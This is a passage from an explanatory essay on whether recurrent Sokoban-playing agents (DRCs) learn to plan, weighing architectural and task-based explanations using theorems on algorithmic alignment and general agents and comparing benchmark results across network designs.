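without pool-and-inject. Counted this way, opposite corners of an eight-by-eight board are seven squares apart, and a signal from one reaches the other during the third tick of a single move. On the boards that Guez and colleagues used, which measure ten by ten with the outer wall, the distance is nine, so the signal only just arrives.

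The figure of nine depends on the feedback link from the last layer to the first. Without that link, a signal could pass up through the layers only once per move, staying in the same layer from one tick to the next, and the longest chain would be D + N − 1 = 5 filters.

Pool-and-inject carries information between squares regardless of distance, but each layer's summary of the whole board is only 64 numbers (32 averages and 32 maxima). This summary can easily carry the information that some target is still empty to every square, but it is poorly suited to tracing a route to that target.

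Routes can also be much longer than the board is wide. A corridor that winds back and forth across an eight-by-eight board can be 34 steps long. In the corridor example, value moved along the route one square at a time. At nine squares per move, it needs four moves to travel 34 steps. If a DRC plans by extending routes locally, it should need several moves, or some thinking time, to finish its longest plans.

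### From what a network can compute to what it learns

An architecture's ability to represent a planning algorithm does not establish that training will find it. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. If the ability to represent a planning algorithm were enough to make training likely to find it, training would be just as likely to find it in a recurrent network with a flat memory, and the layout of the ConvLSTM would explain nothing. The argument is incomplete without a reason why some architectures learn a computation more readily than others that could also represent it.

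In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) base an argument from architecture on how much data learning requires. They compare plain fully connected networks with graph neural networks, which repeatedly update a description of each object by combining it with descriptions of other objects. For a fixed number of objects, a large enough plain network can represent every function that a graph network can, so if the two perform differently on new examples, the difference must come from how they generalise.

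Their explanation is algorithmic alignment. Suppose some algorithm solves the task, and each module of the network could carry out one step of it. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples a module needs to learn step fᵢ to a chosen accuracy. A network with n modules aligns with the task at level M if

n × maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A small M means every step is easy to learn. For example, the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeating one step, which sets the distance to each place to the smallest value of "distance to a neighbour plus the length of the link from that neighbour". A graph network already repeats steps and combines information from neighbours, so it only needs to learn that step, whereas a plain network has to learn the entire loop.

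Xu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, an approximate upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn a whole task. For the simple task of adding up the squared differences between all pairs of objects, the bound is larger for a plain network than for a graph network by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects. With 64 objects, the number of squares on a Sokoban board, that factor is on the order of 4,000.

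Their experiments fit the theory. In a game that amounts to finding shortest paths with unknown costs, only graph networks with at least four repetitions generalised well. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples improved the test accuracy of a four-repetition network by 23 per cent. It improved accuracy by 0.2 per cent for a network that processes each object separately and adds up the results.

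Tamar and colleagues ran a similar comparison within planning. They let each repetition use different weights, so the network could still compute everything it could before but had more weights to learn. Success on sixteen-by-sixteen maps fell from 98.2 to 91.9 per cent with a fifth of the training data, and from 99.3 to 95.6 per cent with all of it.

The form of the input also matters. Xu and colleagues tested whether networks could compute the difference in value between the most and least valuable of a set of treasures. A plain network scored 9 per cent, but it scored perfectly when the treasures were sorted by value, because the task was then a single subtraction. Sokoban agents get similar help from a board laid out as a grid. One could test how much the grid helps by shuffling the squares in the same way on every board. The input would contain the same information, but squares that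 are adjacent on the board would no longer be adjacent in the input to the filters. If the argument from architecture is right, a DRC should learn much more slowly on shuffled boards, while a plain network should learn at nearly the same speed as before.

### What alignment leaves open

Algorithmic alignment makes the last step of the argument more plausible, but a Sokoban agent doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct answer for its own step, whereas a DRC trains all at once from a reward that doesn't label intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues leave the theory of simultaneous training to later work, although their experiments train networks that way and show the same pattern. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) describes the advantage as proven in the "NTK regime", an idealisation in which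 networks are extremely wide and their weights barely move during training.

The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting, so an agent that never gets near a solution may never see the data it needs. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the data needed, so a network with a worse bound might still learn quickly.

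The theory also gives no reason to expect that repeated local updates will solve Sokoban in general, because Sokoban is NP-hard on boards of unlimited size. Xu and colleagues restrict the theory to exact algorithms, and they correctly predicted that graph networks would fail on another NP-hard problem, subset sum, which is to decide whether some of a set of numbers add up to zero. A network designed to go through every subset scored 98 per cent on the same problem. An approximate method may be good enough for Sokoban on a small board with four boxes, but the theory doesn't cover approximate methods.

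Most importantly for world models, alignment concerns whether a network learns the right answers, and several algorithms may give the same answers. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short research note from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, gives an example. Its author trained a recurrent convolutional network on nine-by-nine mazes, with the correct path as the label, and plotted its output over 40 repetitions on a 33 × 33 maze. The network seemed to find squares with walls on three sides, mark them as dead ends, and spread those marks along the passages until only the route between start and goal remained. This method differs from value iteration, which would have been a natural guess.

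The author inferred from the plots that the network fills in dead ends, and didn't test this by intervention, so the description could be wrong in its details. But dead-end filling suits the training. These mazes have only one route between any two points, so comparing distances would not have helped. The author also scored the network after a random number of repetitions, which favoured a method that gives usable answers early. Dead-end filling requires a map of the walls and a rule about which squares connect, but not values or separate predictions for each action. The architecture made a local, repeated computation likely, and the task and the training seem to have determined which computation the network learned.

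Even a built-in planning loop doesn't guarantee good planning. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a trained value iteration network often got trapped in local minima of its value function and stopped moving.

### What the researchers expected

Guez and colleagues described the biases of convolutions and LSTMs as "weak but common", and they wanted to know whether planning could arise without a special bias towards it. Yet in the same paper they credited value iteration networks with a "well-matched inductive bias" for visible grids with local transitions. The DRC also has local filters and repeated updates, which are much of what makes that bias a good match. Its biases are weak compared with those of a network built around a particular algorithm, but they are fairly strong for a grid game. Guez and colleagues called the agent's success "perhaps surprising",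 but they were referring to how well it played and took no position on whether a map inside the network would be surprising.

Bush and colleagues used an argument from architecture to decide what to look for. They reasoned that an agent would plan better with concepts tied to single squares than with concepts about the whole board, because each square in Sokoban changes according to its surroundings. They also wrote that such concepts "seem natural for DRC agents", since the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. They therefore hypothesised that the information about each square would be at the matching position in the memory, and their probes found it there.

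Bush and colleagues correctly hypothesized what the agent would represent and where. A correct hypothesis is better evidence that a finding was to be expected than an explanation produced afterwards, though they published theirs together with the result. They learned how the agent builds its plans by inspecting examples. They report that plans grow forward from boxes as well as backward from targets, whereas in value iteration information flows only backward from rewards. The architecture permits both kinds of growth because both are local, but someone reasoning from value iteration alone would have predicted only backward growth.

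Although they regard the location of the concepts as natural, they present their work as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush calls the agent "especially well-suited" to learning to plan in a game with local grid dynamics and describes its repeated ticks as slightly atypical. He suspects that the finding holds more broadly but leaves open under what conditions an agent can learn to plan without an explicit model.

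Readers of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post in which FAR AI researchers announced their replication of the DRC, discussed what the network was doing more than whether anyone should have expected it. The post presents the agent as a possible mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. One commenter agreed that the agent was among the best candidates. Another asked what evidence there was that it used extra thinking time to search, since it might instead be extracting more complex features of the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would.

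The two possibilities in that question overlap, because a deep feature extractor can also be a planner. As Tamar and colleagues note, an ordinary convolutional network with enough layers could perform the same computation as a value iteration network. Extra ticks give a DRC more depth whether or not it uses that depth to plan, so its performance could improve with more thinking time in either case.

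## The argument from the task

A second explanation attributes the DRC's world model to the task rather than the architecture. An agent that can reach many different goals must represent how the world responds to its actions, so any sufficiently capable network will contain a transition model, whatever its architecture. If this is right, a network with a flat memory that plays as well as a DRC should contain much the same world model.

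### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby gave an early version of this argument in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator acts on a system to keep it steady, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem concerns an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such an agent must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model.

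A policy of this kind need not contain any knowledge. An agent that steps left at every move in a corridor of five squares always ends up in the leftmost square. The agent is an ideal regulator because the outcome is perfectly predictable. Yet its policy is the same for every state and would be the same in a corridor of fifty squares.

The premises also fit trained networks poorly. Reinforcement learning maximises return, not the predictability of the environment, and a DRC outputs a probability for each action instead of always choosing the same one. Even where the premises hold, the conclusion is only about which actions the agent takes in which states, not what happens inside it.

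### A theorem about general agents

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume the environment has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that the environment is "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

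The agent receives a goal along with its observations, and its policy is deterministic. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in a sequence or as alternatives joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, "Eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of 2.

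The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent on every goal up to depth n. If the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, for example, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate every transition probability in the environment from the policy of any such agent. They use "world model" to mean this set of estimates, which is a transition model, whereas the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg covers only states.

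### How the agent's first move reveals a probability

Their method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose one square of a floor is icy, and a step to the right from it succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenter doesn't know this number and can only set goals and watch what the agent does. The goal is to do one of the following:

- start with action A, then try the icy step ten times and succeed at most k times; or
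- start with action B, then try the icy step ten times and succeed more than k times.

After each attempt the agent has to return to the icy square, which it can always do because the environment is communicating and the goal has no time limit. Only the number of successes is uncertain, and it follows a binomial distribution. The agent's first move commits it to one side of the bet, so the move shows which side it treats as more likely.

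| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 |

The experimenter repeats the question with k rising from 0 to 10. A perfect agent starts with B as long as k is 6 or less and switches to A at 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely side of the bet if that side is at least half as likely as the other. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole transition model.

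Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two steps in the sequence and the opening move takes one. A hundred attempts make a goal of depth 201. For the icy step, the bound gives:

| Regret δ | Largest error at depth 21 | Largest error at depth 201 |
| --- | --- | --- |
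| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 |

An agent with a regret of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 201, its policy determines the transition probability slightly more precisely than the policy of an agent with a regret of 0.1 on goals of depth 21. The error can still be large relative to p when p is very small, so the agent may have learned little about rare transitions.

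When p is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. One attempt is enough, because one side of the bet is impossible and any agent with δ below 1 must choose the other. Sokoban's rules are deterministic, so one could read them exactly from the policy of an agent that met all the assumptions there.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that no better method exists for agents concerned only with the next step. If an agent always picks the action most likely to bring about a chosen set of states immediately, its choices reveal which action is at least as good as the others. They don't limit any single probability, because all the actions might be equally likely to succeed, with any probability from 0 to 1.

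A DRC's discount factor still gives weight to rewards dozens of steps ahead, so it isn't short-sighted in this way. But depth in the theorem is the number of stages in a goal, and the stages of the goals used in the proof repeat one transition, which is a different kind of long task from solving a long Sokoban level.

### An experiment on a random environment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

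For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations for each pair of state and action, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

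Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the proven bound meaningless, but the method still worked. Low average regret seemed to be enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a bound that depends on average regret over the test goals and also holds for stochastic policies.

However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the method then recovered those probabilities from the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it isn't evidence that a model-free agent acquires one.

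### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the policy is deterministic. Dropping it matters for DRC agents because they output probabilities. The experimenter now looks for the value of k at which the agent goes from favouring B to favouring A. This works only if δ is below 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at the start of every bet gives an agent at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent with δ = 1/2 could choose this way, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices.

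The bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. For the icy step and a regret of 0.1, it is 0.34 after 10 attempts and 0.07 after 100, compared with 0.15 and 0.05. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, because an agent that randomises can manage with less understanding than a deterministic one.

The second assumption is that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when it doesn't, even in a world where every state looks the same. An agent can still achieve these goals in such a world because there is no time limit. After its first move it can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, so it only needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win.

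Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem depends heavily on how the goals are phrased. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Penalising slow agents might also make the theorem false.

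The same point applies to the original theorem. In a fully visible world, too, an agent can complete these goals by wandering, and only its first choice requires knowledge. The goals are close to direct questions about the transition probabilities, so it is hardly surprising that an agent has to know the probabilities to answer them well. The theorem gives less reason to expect such knowledge in an agent that is competent at other tasks.

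Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals an agent must handle. "At most seven successes in ten attempts" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of r successes or a single failure. For the icy step, the probability is 0.343 for three successes in a row, 0.240 for four, and 0.3 for a single failure. A perfect agent therefore chooses the run of three over the single failure, but chooses the single failure over the run of four. From these two choices, the experimenter can work out that p lies between 0.682 and 0.725. Richens and colleagues had already used runs like these in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents with regret below 1/2, the error shrinks at a rate of log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

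### Whether a Sokoban agent is general enough

Sokoban violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because some pushes can't be undone. An agent therefore often can't repeat a push ten times from the same position. Counting the start of each new level as a transition would make old positions reachable again, but nobody trains these agents on goals that span several levels.

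The requirement of generality is a bigger obstacle, because a DRC agent has no input for a goal and is always rewarded for getting boxes onto targets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier theorems treat an agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and find the world model by changing the task. This method can't be used on an agent that has no separate input for the task.

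The theorem requires competence at goals that no Sokoban level sets, such as pushing a box into a corner on purpose and leaving it there. To play well, an agent needs to know that such a push is bad, but not exactly which position follows. The targets move from level to level, so one might count each arrangement as a different goal. An experimenter could even build levels in which the first step commits the agent to one of two routes, only one of which works, so that the agent's choice reveals something about what it knows. Those levels would still leave out many of the goals the theorem requires.

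Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. The argument from the task therefore supports the modest prediction that a Sokoban agent will model the effects of moves that matter for solving levels and may model little else. This fits Bush's view that the DRC's implicit model doesn't capture the game's full dynamics.

Nayebi also proves a theorem about memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but require opposite, confident predictions about what comes next. An agent whose memory is the same after both must get at least one prediction wrong, so an agent with low enough regret must have a different memory after each. This is closer to a claim about what is inside the network, but it barely applies to Sokoban. The board is fully visible, so two histories that end in the same position have the same possible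 futures, apart from the number of steps left in the episode. The task does not force a DRC to remember anything about the board, although remembering unfinished computations may help it play.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) found that agents with a built-in model, trained on one task, can also succeed without accurate predictions. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. TD-MPC2 agents earned a reward of 865 when given a single camera image and the velocities, and 878 when given the exact state. But the models of the agents given the image scored 5 out of 100 for predicting 30 steps ahead, compared with 83.4 for those given the exact state.

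This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because balancing one pole is far from being good at every goal up to some depth. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that the built-in model lacks. They present their results as counterexamples to the claim that success implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all such agents behave this way. Still, the results make it unsafe to infer that an agent has a transition model from a high score on Sokoban alone.

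### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but doesn't show what the agent uses the model for, such as planning. The theorem applies even to an agent that consists of an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities by asking this agent to choose between bets. Yet the agent never predicts anything, because it only looks up one entry and acts on it. The experimenter computes each probability from many entries.

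Neural networks are much too small to be such tables, which is a reason to expect them to store knowledge in less space. They could do this by learning a compact rule that applies to many goals, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

A linear probe reads a network's activations at one moment, whereas Richens and colleagues query the policy repeatedly with different goals and combine the answers. They argue that a general agent's activations must encode a world model because its policy depends on them. This follows for the activations produced across all the queries together, but not for the activations from any single query, which may not contain a transition probability that a simple function could recover. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition would require that if extended to transitions.

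The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If an agent had an accurate model but planned badly with it, its choices would be poor, and the recovery method could miss the model while a probe might still find it. Neither method shows that the agent uses the model; that requires an intervention.

If an agent met all the theorem's assumptions, the probability that someone could extract a transition model from its policy would be 1, so doing so would carry zero bits of surprise. It could still be surprising to find that the agent plans at decision time, or to find where and in what form it stores its knowledge. The theorem applies equally to a ConvLSTM, a flat recurrent network and a table, so, unlike the argument from architecture, it can't explain why the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board.

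### A general agent without a recoverable model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from constant interaction with it, without internal representations. Under the theorem's assumptions, a general agent could not support his view by lacking a recoverable transition model, because the recovery method works for any agent that satisfies them. If the method failed on a real agent, at least one assumption would have to be false, most likely the assumption of generality. The agent would then be bad at some of the goals in the test, however impressive it was at others.

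The theorem may also fail to apply because of the environment. Outside simple games, an agent rarely sees the full state, and the rules may change over time. An agent that observes and corrects itself at every step, as Brooks had in mind, could do well there without meeting the theorem's conditions.

Failing to find a model with probes would be weaker evidence, because the agent might encode its knowledge in a form that probes can't detect. If a Sokoban agent turned out to have no transition model, the theorem would still hold, but the argument from the task would no longer apply to Sokoban.

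One could test the argument from the task by training two DRCs with the same architecture, one on the usual objective and the other on many objectives, including odd ones such as leaving a chosen box in a chosen corner, and then comparing how much information each network encodes about moves that are useless for solving ordinary levels. If the task determines what an agent learns, the second network should encode much more. If both encoded the same amount, that would favour the architecture or the training method as the explanation, since learning the exact result of a hopeless push does little to help an agent meet the usual objective.

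## Behavioural evidence across architectures

If a board-shaped memory explains the DRC's abilities, networks without one should be clearly worse at the same game. Very different networks should instead reach a similar level, given enough training, if the task explains those abilities. Guez and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind, testing seven types of network on the same Sokoban levels. They judged planning by behaviour partly because a definition based on inner workings might exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

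### Seven networks on Sokoban

| Network | Design | Test levels solved after 20 million steps (%) | After 1 billion steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, no memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Learned model of the game, used to simulate play | 21 | 84 |
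| Flat LSTM(3,3) | Three layers and three ticks like the DRC, but a flat memory | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | Layers that copy value iteration | 12 | 56 |

The last two networks and I2A have planning machinery built in, but all three performed worse than a plain convolutional network. Even I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agents), which has an explicit transition model trained to predict the next frame and the reward, failed on sixteen times as many levels as the DRC. These results do not fit the simplest explanation from design, that a network plans well because it was designed to plan.

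The comparison has weaknesses. Guez and colleagues tuned the training settings for the DRC on Sokoban itself. They tried 102 combinations of settings for the value iteration network and averaged the best five runs, but that network had only about 62,500 parameters, and one value per square is a poor fit for a game with movable boxes. I2A had scored 90 per cent in its original publication. Guez and colleagues attribute the drop to their use of a fixed set of training levels, which I2A overfitted, and to training its model alongside the agent instead of beforehand.

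A different pattern in the table favours the argument from architecture. The top three networks process the board with convolutions and keep its layout until just before the output. The flat LSTM and ATreeC, which flatten the board into a list before their main computation, solved 74 and 57 per cent. Only the value iteration network keeps the layout and still does badly. Guez and colleagues concluded that memories with a spatial layout contribute significantly in two-dimensional puzzles, and that recurrence alone is not enough.

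The flat LSTM not only lost the board's layout but also had less room to store information, which may explain some of its deficit. A fully connected layer compressed the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200 before it reached the memory. The LSTM's three cell states held 600 numbers in total, against 9,600 for a DRC(3,3) on the same ten-by-ten boards. In five Atari games, the flat LSTM received the encoded picture uncompressed, and the DRC was clearly better in two games and about equal in the other three.

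Navigation in a simple gridworld gave a different ranking. On 32 × 32 grids with obstacles, the value iteration network solved 80 per cent of levels after a million steps, compared with 30 per cent for the DRC and 3 per cent for a convolutional network. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent, the value iteration network 97 and the convolutional network 90. The value iteration network's built-in algorithm fits this task, and it made learning much faster but hardly changed the final result, roughly as algorithmic alignment would predict. It also helped that Guez and colleagues gave the value iteration network the agent's location in the gridworld, while in Sokoban it had to learn where to look.

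### Layers, ticks and memory

DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times per move, DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, and DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times. Each makes nine convolutional updates per move, so a signal can travel equally far in all three. On the ordinary Sokoban levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but eventually reached about the same performance. DRC(1,9) was less effective. It reuses one layer's weights for all nine updates, so it has no more parameters than DRC(1,1).

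When Guez and colleagues trained on the medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), solving 94 per cent of levels compared with 91.5 per cent. Repeating the same computation within a move is therefore useful but not essential, as long as the network gets its depth another way. Gates seem to matter more. A simpler convolutional memory, with gates but no cell state and half as many parameters in its recurrent layers, performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM, while one without gates was unstable.

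The ResNet has depth but no memory, and it solved 96 per cent of the ordinary levels. That makes memory look like a luxury until the levels get harder. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs for two billion steps, the DRC led by only 99.3 to 97.9 per cent on ordinary levels, but by 76.6 to 59.4 on medium ones. Their ResNet had 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC, so the DRC did not win by being larger. (Guez and colleagues had printed a figure of 52.6 million for their ResNet, but they later confirmed that some of their parameter counts were typographical errors.)

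Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, isolated the effect of memory more carefully by training pairs of ConvLSTM agents on Sokoban with approximately the same amount of computation per move. One agent in each pair carried its memory over to the next move and the other did not. Both made a single pass through their layers per move. The agents with memory did better at all three computing budgets and stopped benefiting from extra layers at a depth of two to four. At the smallest budget, the agents without memory needed eight layers to reach their best score, which was much lower, and at the largest budget they were still improving at sixteen.

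Both agents in a pair had the same board-shaped layers, so layout cannot explain the difference between them. Because an agent sees the whole board at every move, the only useful thing it can carry over from earlier moves is unfinished computation. The results suggest that carrying this over can replace depth within a move. This is a more specific finding than "convolutions suit grids", but it is still about the agent's design.

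### Small training sets and extra boxes

To test generalisation, Guez and colleagues restricted the number of different levels an agent saw in training. With 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. The larger network generalised better, although in supervised learning one might expect it to memorise more. With only 1,000 levels, agents did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect that a varied set includes easy levels that prepare an agent for harder ones, and that a small set lacks them.

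"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" also took agents trained on Sokoban levels with four boxes and tested them with up to seven. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 per cent. The original I2A paper reported a loss of 34 per cent in the same test.

DRC(1,1) has the same kind of memory and local filters as the larger network but did not generalise as well, which suggests that this layout alone is not sufficient for a general method of play. DRC(1,1) also has about 300,000 fewer parameters and does a third of the computation per move, and the experiment does not show which of these differences limited its generalisation.

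### Thinking time

An agent that plans as it acts should do better with extra time to think. Guez and colleagues' DRC agents solved about 5 per cent more of the medium levels when given up to ten extra steps, and Bush and colleagues later found that their own DRC improved on both medium and hard levels. Guez and colleagues found no such improvement in a flat LSTM. The LSTM had one layer and one tick, but its size is unlikely to be the reason, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1), which also has one layer and one tick, benefits from extra steps. However, the flat LSTM was a much weaker player and may have had no useful computation to continue.

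The choice of levels probably magnifies the effect. Guez and colleagues filtered the medium set with a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped at every step. The levels it failed are the ones where carrying computation from step to step is likely to help.

In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and more than sixteen lowered it slightly. Levels that an agent solved only with more thinking had longer optimal solutions on average. These results fit the idea that a DRC extends routes locally. At nine squares per move, six steps are enough for even a long winding corridor, so further steps should add little.

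The extra thinking time changed how the agent played as well as how often it won. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not with none, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. According to *Pacing Outside the Box*, the agent with thinking time placed its first three boxes later and its last one sooner, giving up quick rewards from moves that would have blocked the level.

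Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the benefit of thinking steps during training by comparing eight steps with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. On hard levels it grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then held steady, but on medium levels it slowly declined. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) had reported the same rapid rise and slow decline on the easier levels in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*.

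Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network gets better at judging when a medium level needs thought, and so needs less extra thinking time. A simpler explanation may be that the agent had fewer failures left to fix. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, the share of medium levels that it failed without extra thinking time fell from 52.1 to 23.4 per cent. The gain would therefore have more than halved even if thinking time rescued a constant share of failures. The early rise is more informative about whether the ability is surprising. An ability that appears in the first 4 per cent of training seems easy to learn with this design, though a single task and design can't show how much each contributed.

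### Pacing

DRC agents sometimes give themselves thinking time by walking in a loop at the start of a level and returning to where they began without touching a box. In the setup of Taufeeque and colleagues, each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, so a six-step loop reduces it by 0.6 and delays all later rewards. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most beginning in the first five steps, and ran several tests to see whether the cycles were accidental.

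Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of its early cycles. In another test, the agent was made to stand still just before it would have walked a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following the path it would have taken after the cycle. The median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps long. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that 82.39 per cent of cycles disappeared when the agent first stood still for an equivalent time.

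In the most direct test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the incentives by retraining the agent with an action that let it stand still, which the original agent could not choose to do. Standing still carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for moving remained 0.1. Agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total time spent in cycles and standing still stayed about the same, so waiting had replaced walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues regard performance as similar across these agents, although the share of levels solved fell from 70 to 60 per cent, a non-trivial loss.

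Pacing depends on the architecture in that it helps only an agent with memory. A ResNet that returns to its starting square sees the same board and computes the same output, so it gains nothing from the detour, whereas a DRC returns with a changed memory. But nobody designed the DRC to use that memory to gain extra computation, and the reward discourages every wasted step. Taufeeque and colleagues call the behaviour surprising. It is less surprising in hindsight, because hasty pushes can ruin a level, extra computation prevents some of them, and walking in a circle was the only safe way to get that computation.

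### Repeated computation without a map

All the successful agents so far process the board as a grid. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether repeated computation helps without that layout. Their network, the interpolation recurrent unit or IRU, uses ordinary linear layers and has no convolutions. For each decision it starts with a memory c₀ of zeros and applies the same update N times to the same input x:

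fᵢ = σ(FORGET(x, tanh cᵢ))
Iᵢ = tanh(INPUT(x, tanh cᵢ))
cᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ ⊙ cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ⊙ Iᵢ

FORGET and INPUT are learned linear layers, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep and how much to replace with the new proposal I. More repetitions add computation without adding parameters.

Two controls separate those quantities. A plain fully connected network had about as many parameters as the IRU but did less computation. A ResNet had a similar depth, about five times as many parameters and about twice the computation. One set of tasks, Boxpick, resembles Sokoban on a six-by-six grid, but the agent picks boxes up and carries them, so it can't push one into a corner and get it stuck. The other, Lights Out, is a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips its neighbours and the agent has to produce a given pattern.

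| Training task | IRU, 10 repetitions (%) | ResNet (%) | Plain network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxpick, four boxes to a neighbouring quarter | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Boxpick, two of four boxes out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3 × 3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the first task, the ResNet solved 45.7 per cent after a tenth of the training, compared with 88.0 per cent for the IRU, but it eventually caught up. Ghugare and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks that needed more steps than any in training. For example, agents that had only moved boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The IRU beat the plain network on every such test and beat the ResNet on most.

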